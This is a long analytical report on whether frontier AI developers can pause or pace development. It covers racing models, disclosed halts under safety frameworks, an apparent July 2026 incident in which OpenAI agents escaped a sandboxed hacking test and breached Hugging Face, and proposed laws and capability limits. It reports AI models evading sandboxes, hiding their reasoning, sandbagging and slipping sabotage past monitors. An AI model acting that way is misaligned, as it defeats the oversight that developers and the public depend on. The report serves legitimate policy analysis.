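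Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is one. It is a prisoner's dilemma if a company that had agreed to stop would start again when it could do so secretly, and no public statement can prove whether a company would. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call for pacing, but executives would support a joint stop in either kind of race, because everyone prefers it to a joint race.

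Fudenberg and Koh's model adds that the size of the danger decides which outcomes are stable, even for firms that care only about profit. Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, that a rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Slowing to that safe pace costs a firm about 10 percentage points of yearly growth if it slows alone. If both slow, it costs about 5, because the rival is doing less damage. On these invented figures, the model's results are roughly as follows:

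- If racing carries a yearly risk of disaster below 5%, permanent joint pacing is not stable, because each firm would rather race.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, constant racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

When the risk is in the highest range, a leading firm that seeks profit would slow down out of self-interest. The risk has to be that high because firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would start slowing down at a lower level of risk.

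### When "I stop if you stop" works

A conditional promise is most useful in a prisoner's dilemma. If each side could promise to do whatever the other does, and carry that promise out instantly, neither could race alone. Both would get 2.5 if they stopped or 1.0 if they raced, so each would choose to stop.

Two such promises are not enough, however, because both sides can keep them while racing. If A says "I will stop if B does" and B says the same about A, each can wait forever. Anthropic's current commitment to match its competitors' safety has this weakness, because it depends on all of them being careful. If every developer adopted that wording, they could all keep racing without breaking it. The promises need a trigger, such as a fixed date, or a leader willing to stop first for a limited time and see who follows.

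They also need verification, because a side that races in secret can collect the 3.2. Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheat in time. If they do, the other side resumes racing and both end up with 1.0. On Gan's numbers, the cheat can expect p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once p reaches about 32%. The threat to resume racing is credible because the honest side prefers 1.0 to the 0.6 it would get by staying stopped.

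A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but a rival that miscalculates and cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Preventing secret racing, rather than just making it unprofitable, would therefore require much better inspections. Detecting a cheat in time also becomes harder as the pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating and a cheat can catch up with the frozen leader faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, so after two years inspectors have to work about twice as fast to have the same chance of catching a cheat. If monitoring becomes too expensive, the agreement collapses, which happens after about 19 months in the example.

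Verification is easier in a Trust world because nobody wants to cheat. Inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped. With the numbers above, evidence that raised each side's confidence past two-thirds would be enough.

Secrecy makes a joint stop harder in the models where rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new AI model until they release it. In the middle range of risk, pacing holds only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before rivals react. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous, but in their older model each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms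 can change speed at any time, so they can use what they know to punish a rival that breaks away. Letting rivals inspect each other's unreleased models may therefore be dangerous unless they have also agreed how to respond to what they find.

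## Has a safety framework ever stopped a developer?

If stopping alone is as damaging as developers fear, few are likely to have done it. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed at least nine steps of the kind their frameworks are supposed to produce, from extra filters to halts in training. Nearly all the halts and delays were short or partial, and in about half the cases the company seems to have acted without a rule requiring it to. The clearest example of a framework slowing a developer down is OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, which was released to the public less than four weeks later.

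| Kind of step | Case | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in training | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run until 28 August 2026 | No |
| Stop in internal use | OpenAI pauses access to a long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Apparently not |
| Delayed training | Anthropic delays the first stage of training for a recent model, disclosed November 2026 | Apparently not |
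| Delayed release | OpenAI holds back Astra, August 2026 | Yes |
| Delayed release | Anthropic holds back new advanced models for six weeks, November 2026 | No |
| Restricted release | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners, first half of 2026 | No |
| Restricted release | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5 to partners and releases a more heavily filtered version to everyone else, June 2026 | In part |
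| Release with added safeguards | Anthropic switches on its ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Yes |
| Release with added safeguards | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High in hacking, February 2026 | Yes |

### Safeguards that were ready in time

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. It could not do so for its new model, so the ASL-3 protections became compulsory. The company had been preparing for this, and there is no sign that it caused any delay. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a non-binding plan with four layers of defence against misuse. The company would limit who got access, filter questions and answers as they appeared, check conversations afterwards with slower monitoring systems, and respond quickly to newly discovered jailbreaks.

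When an if-then commitment works as intended, the developer sees a threshold coming, builds the safeguards in time, and never needs to halt. Few halts could therefore mean that a framework is working well, or that the company will call any safeguards sufficient. Checking whether the safeguards existed before the dangerous ability did helps tell these two cases apart.

Safety frameworks seem to have affected what developers did in biology. OpenAI followed much the same course as Anthropic. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts.

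The record in hacking is weaker. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in that field, and its framework required safeguards against misuse before the release. OpenAI improved the safeguards with each later model, but when it tried a set of jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also treated as High, the model refused only 59% of the forbidden requests. OpenAI also runs automatic filters and looks for abusive accounts, so this does not mean that 41% of attackers would have succeeded. But those other safeguards would have to stop the many forbidden requests that the model does not refuse.

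### Models that only partners could use

Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, although it was not obliged to restrict the release. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, attributes the decision to a large jump in capabilities. Anthropic instead gave the model to partners for defensive work.

A commenter on the online essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the card's statement that this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic had taken the sentence to mean that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The commenter replied that Anthropic was only separating a specific threat from the danger of an AI that is too powerful in general. Both may be right. Helping users to hack isn't one of the four dangerous abilities in the current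 policy, so the policy could not have required Anthropic to withhold a model for that reason.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, described in its *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card*. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The biology filters are part of Anthropic's plan to keep its protections at least as strong as those of May 2025. The hacking filters were again the company's choice.

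A developer that restricts a release gives up revenue and probably prevents a good deal of misuse. But it can still use the model and train successors, so the restriction doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It also isn't what the scientists asked for, which was to stop development.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got round the barriers of their sealed environment and joined in an attack on outside systems, mainly Hugging Face's. The incident is a good test of the framework because OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack and several reasons to stop afterwards.

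OpenAI listed its decisions in a technical report on 26 August:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. OpenAI mentions no halt.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required.
- **5 July:** After an outage and another alert, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' passwords. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
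- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and then block it from running at all. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems, between 11 and 13 July.
- **23 July:** OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. It found and shut down one more copy on 29 July.
- **25 July:** It stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it.

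OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning stopped some training of models that had nothing to do with the attack, including some of Astra's. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted its largest on 28 August. It has not published when that hold began, but if it was soon after 20 July, the run waited more than five weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

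These halts were real, but they came late. The decision to stop the test came eight weeks after the first sightings in May. On 26 August OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post summarising that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should" have.

### Which rule did OpenAI apply?

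OpenAI has not cited any passage of its framework that required the training pause. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI said it wanted to take the time needed to meet its own standards and needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. In its first public account of the attack, updated in late July, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the framework once it finished its review. By then it had already shut down the models.

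The framework has one clause that halts development, and it applies to models with Critical ability. OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level, so it did not give the research model behind the attack that rating. Arguably it should have. A model is Critical in hacking if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the agents defeated production security controls and "successfully attack[ed] hardened production environments". They also used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could reply that its definition describes what a model can do, whereas this attack took hundreds of agents sharing what they learned. But a developer can run hundreds of copies of any model, so if the threshold ignores this, models will probably reach Critical ability in practice before they are rated Critical.

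OpenAI's rule for models with High hacking ability also seems relevant. It requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before any large-scale internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol had that rating, and its agents played a smaller part in the attack. According to METR, the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The framework doesn't make clear whether a test counts as "internal deployment". If it doesn't, the rule exempts tests, where a company gives a dangerous model the most freedom.

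OpenAI had anticipated the general danger. The same part of the framework warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. That passage gives this as a reason for the threshold but includes no instructions for what to do if it happens.

The pause did not obviously weaken OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as great, but on 3 September it released its most capable public model yet. This fits the view that a pause of several weeks does much less competitive damage than one of several years.

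### A quicker rule for stopping

After the attack, OpenAI adopted a different kind of halt rule, which does not depend on rating a model. Monitors now check all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

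If this rule had applied on 27 June and the system had ranked that alert as severe, the on-call staff would have had to pause the test, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company eventually wants severe alerts to stop a run automatically.

The rule has two weaknesses. It appears in blog posts, and OpenAI has only promised to add its new safeguards to the framework. It also depends on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI's newer models are harder to monitor this way.

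OpenAI had paused one model earlier in the summer without any such rule. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. It credited the discovery to gradual deployment, in which a company widens access in steps and learns from each.

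Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But when Axios compared the companies in August, only OpenAI had paused work. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. The guardrails may have prevented the worst misbehaviour, but Anthropic's own incident shows that they did not prevent all misbehaviour.

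### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Astra model is the best evidence that a safety framework can slow a developer. OpenAI tested the model over a few days in early August, concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and announced this the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

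The halt clause applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed new security controls in the announcement, so on a literal reading the halt could have ended the day it began. OpenAI went further and paused every activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls until teams installed them, but it never stopped work on Astra as a whole. By 18 August some training and testing met the standard, while a significant number of other jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems first.

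On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra now refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, and at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems if given the chance while working on the hardest tasks from the July hacking test, some of them impossible. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

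That last result is encouraging, but OpenAI based the test on the July attack and had been training its newer models against the behaviour seen there. A perfect score is weaker evidence of how they would behave in situations nobody has thought of, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

OpenAI published contrary evidence on the day of the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol.

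Under the framework, if a model with High or Critical ability turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should hold up even though it can do so. OpenAI lists this as a "potential response", so it is weaker than the halt clause. In effect, the company relied mainly on Astra's good behaviour for protection, with monitoring as a backup. That is defensible only if its tests of that behaviour are sound.

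It's also hard to know how much of the delay was due to the framework. OpenAI was still repairing its systems after the July attack, and some of Astra's training had already stopped for that reason. Without the framework, OpenAI would probably still have delayed Astra, though perhaps for less time. But the framework clearly added a rule, written 16 months earlier, that once a model reached a certain level, OpenAI had to protect it during development as well as at release.

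### Thresholds in Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so crossing a threshold no longer requires it to stop. Its risk assessments are now the main public record of how close its models have come to the thresholds.

The first sabotage risk report of 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic launched the previous Opus model, it promised to write such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

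In a later assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Keeping the model from the public does not address this danger, because an AI company that uses its own model is also at risk. Anthropic let its technical staff, including an internal stress-testing team, read the passages it had removed from the public text, and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It asked both groups whether the removals were appropriate.

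By the time of the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models were at or near the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, and in November the company told investors it had met the threshold. This did not oblige Anthropic to halt, because its commitments to delay also depend on evidence about competitors.

Each Risk Report must also explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risk. Amodei gave the company's general reason in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though building it too fast would be reckless. But this reason applies to any model at any level of risk, so it can't help anyone decide which model should wait. The decision on Mythos Preview was more informative because Anthropic tied it to a measured jump in that model's capabilities.

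### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that by late November many staff at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

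The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no count of the staff who hold each view. Worried staff are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But one of their claims matches what OpenAI has published. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading cover story for the people watching, and OpenAI reported in September that Astra was better at concealing its reasoning than its predecessor. Neither company denied the general picture in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow more security work.

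Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would satisfy every rule that applies only to release, but much of the risk would remain, as the July attack showed. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for that attack. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of a Critical model during its development. If researchers don't know how to control such a model, those safeguards don't exist and OpenAI should halt its development. If the most pessimistic insiders are right, the framework should already be stopping OpenAI. Anthropic has no equivalent rule, only a promise from Amodei to stop if the company comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

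### Halts that nobody announces

The public learned of Anthropic's delay to pre-training because a spokesperson mentioned it to a reporter, without naming the model or saying how long the delay lasted. A developer can cancel a run or train a model for an extra month, and outsiders will see only a later launch. So the nine cases are a minimum, and frameworks may well have caused other halts that were never made public.

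Decisions not to halt are even harder to find out about. The advice of 27 June became public two months later, and only because the attack that followed was too serious to hide. Companies have more reason to announce that they were careful than to admit that they ignored a warning, so the public record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are.

The dates of the halts rest on OpenAI's word, because the outside investigators' scope did not include checking the claims in its report. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, each so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though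 it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

Ratings of the frameworks don't show whether a halt clause has ever stopped a developer, because raters can score the clause on its wording before anyone uses it. The 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, with a median score of about 18%, measured the quality of the promises, and METR's comparison of the frameworks also covers what developers have promised to do.

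The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 scorecard comes closer to the problem when it finds that leading frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using the company's systems as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published how many severe alerts it receives and how many lead to a pause.

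## Can every developer be made to stop together?

A rule that bound every developer at once would fix two weaknesses in the companies' own promises. No developer could amend the rule to suit itself, and none would lose ground to rivals by obeying it. No such rule exists yet. Current laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In 2026 company leaders made several joint proposals, nearly all to slow AI development without a general stop.

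### What the law requires now

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict or block their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission has no explicit power to halt a training run, and the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg.

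A developer that signs the safety chapter of an EU code of practice promises to go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Of current rules, this comes closest to a duty to stop training. But the developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that ignores a halt clause in its framework therefore breaks the law, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But the company decides what goes into the framework, and it may weaken the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In OpenAI's case, California would probably enforce the Frontier Governance Framework,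 which contains no explicit promise to stop training. Such a law also gives companies a reason to leave their firmest promises out of the documents it covers.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have gone further by forbidding companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, the governor secured an agreement to replace most of the text with rules like California's. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires companies to publish frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

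Suppose that in March 2027 Company A's model becomes able to help novices make a biological weapon. The Commission could keep the model off the European market. In the United States, Company A would have to follow its own framework, and if that framework let it continue training while its engineers built filters, none of the three state laws would stop the training. The lead sponsors of those laws seem to regard them as a beginning. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called that summer's reports of AI agents hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all".

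A court might order developers to stop where regulators can't. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under the main such law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a possible future catastrophe. Even if the suit fails, executives may become less frank about risk once they see their warnings used as evidence.

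### The July petition

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The following month, staff at rival companies made a more cautious request together. "Pacing the Frontier" said that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported.

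The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost half therefore came from one company, and support was uneven across the rival companies. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who lead science at their companies, both signed, though they later disagreed over how to measure progress.

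The signatories left most of the four questions open. They did not say what would trigger a pause, which activities would stop or who would decide. Some went further individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," Axios reported.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's response that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The company had used almost the same words before the 2023 open letter.

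### Amodei's first plan

By early September, company leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

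Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other developers.

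He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The slowdown would begin at once, without a trigger, and would not require developers to stop any particular activity. It differs from the 2023 letter mainly in what counts as compliance. An outsider could check whether a lab had stopped training models above a certain size, but could only guess whether a lab had slowed its training a little, because that depends on how fast it would otherwise have gone.

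According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's essays, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, disagreed. Parekh adds that Washington then called the idea a hoax. The White House nevertheless produced an Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which Amodei describes as advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. By that description, the Accord addresses who checks a developer but not what would make the developer stop.

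The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is even looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

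### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability". These are outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's, who check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They should help with a problem the July incident exposed, which is that visitors who come for a few days see what the company shows them. Someone who works there might notice an unexplained alert in June and ask about it.

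Fortune's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, which makes it harder to rely on the most agreeable one. They would monitor three quantities proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outsider should check it.

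Amodei cites as precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors report to an agency that can order the bank to change, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such agency behind them. Even with that power, supervisors can act too slowly. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

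Evaluators also need to be able to tell the public what they find. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment and, according to METR, explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that the removals mattered to its findings. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the conflict is real, because publishing how one company speeds up its research could speed up the rest. A government agency that could read the evidence in confidence would resolve this conflict better than publishing the evidence or withholding it.

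### A law with the power to block training

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. Parekh summarises them:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
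- Evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The second and fifth of these are halts. Amodei also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. These positions are consistent because he opposes a general stop that begins now and lasts for an unknown time, but supports stopping particular models until their protections catch up. In the terms of the earlier sections, he rejects an immediate pause and asks the government to impose triggered halts.

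Amodei's outline is close to what Bengio and colleagues asked governments for in 2024, and much closer than Anthropic's own policy is. He calls it early and has not yet said what the thresholds should be. If Congress adopted it without setting thresholds, the law could leave developers unrestricted for years.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from negligence lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points but doubts his premise that skilled engineering and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without this premise, and that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. People who share Amodei's belief will want time and good inspectors, while those who don't,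 like Häggström, will think that slowing down achieves little if development still leads to the same outcome.

### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommends that the law set it at 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has set its own at 14 days and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

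The wait delays progress by less than its length because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the work done during a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the company loses *W* − *W*/*s* days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 7 days in a 14-day wait and 30 to 45 days in a wait of 60 to 90. If the new model makes research only a fifth faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by just over two days.

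Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off, Claude will need six more generations to reach the level that worries him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but they would delay progress by only 42 days if every generation doubled the speed of research. The legal version, which Amodei wants Congress to pass, would delay progress by six to nine months. He hoped for an extra year or two, so even this version would probably fall short without the thresholds.

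The rule usefully holds a developer back more when AI is speeding up research more. It also requires someone to look at a new model before the model starts work on its successor. The rule's weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable", because a developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait.

### Measuring how capable a model is

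Any shared threshold needs a scale that every developer can use. In November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay.

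A model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Suppose it gave the four pieces that actually followed probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The "loss" is the average number of times these probabilities must be doubled to reach 1, which is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, or about 5.7, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 5.7 equally likely pieces. A lower score means better prediction.

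Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that anyone wanting to pass a threshold first show they have adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that standard the limit may be near, since Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

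In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a lab that accepted the proposal would have to justify each step before taking it, whereas most current frameworks let developers go ahead unless something alarming turns up. The description is fair, though, as long as the proposal doesn't include a number.

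The idea also resembles the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, but under OpenAI's proposal each lab would stop when its own model reached the limit, whether or not any model had failed a test. Labs would not have to argue about whether a test result was alarming enough, as long as the score reflected how dangerous a model was.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he doubts that it is a good basis for a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

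All three objections have merit. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a lab that had reached the limit could put its spare chips into that riskier stage instead. A lab could also game the limit by leaving poetry and gossip out of the training data, which would make its model worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at hacking. Honest labs would also have trouble comparing scores because they cut text into pieces of different sizes, though they could avoid this problem by scoring whole passages.

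Pachocki had suggested using loss alongside other measurements, so he and Kaplan may not disagree much. Their proposals would be easier to compare if both companies said which other measurements they would accept.

| Proposal | What triggers the stop or slowdown? | What stops or slows? | Exception for competition | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Not specified | Nothing yet; signatories want tools to slow automated AI research | None | Not specified; they ask for the US government's help |
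| Amodei's first essay, September | Nothing; it starts at once | Growth in capabilities, while training continues | None for evaluators; the other steps need rivals or governments to join | Companies, then governments, with evaluators checking |
| Paris Call, November | None | Nothing | None | Each signatory |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | A new model is much more capable, fails a test, or passes a threshold without matching safeguards | Its use in AI research for 60 to 90 days, or its training or release | None mentioned | Government or licensed testers |
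| Anthropic's voluntary wait, November | Training of a model that advances the frontier | Its use in research on stronger models, for 14 days | None | Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman, November | A model reaches a shared limit before its developer shows adequate safeguards | Progress past that limit | None mentioned | Not specified |

### Do the companies have an ulterior motive?

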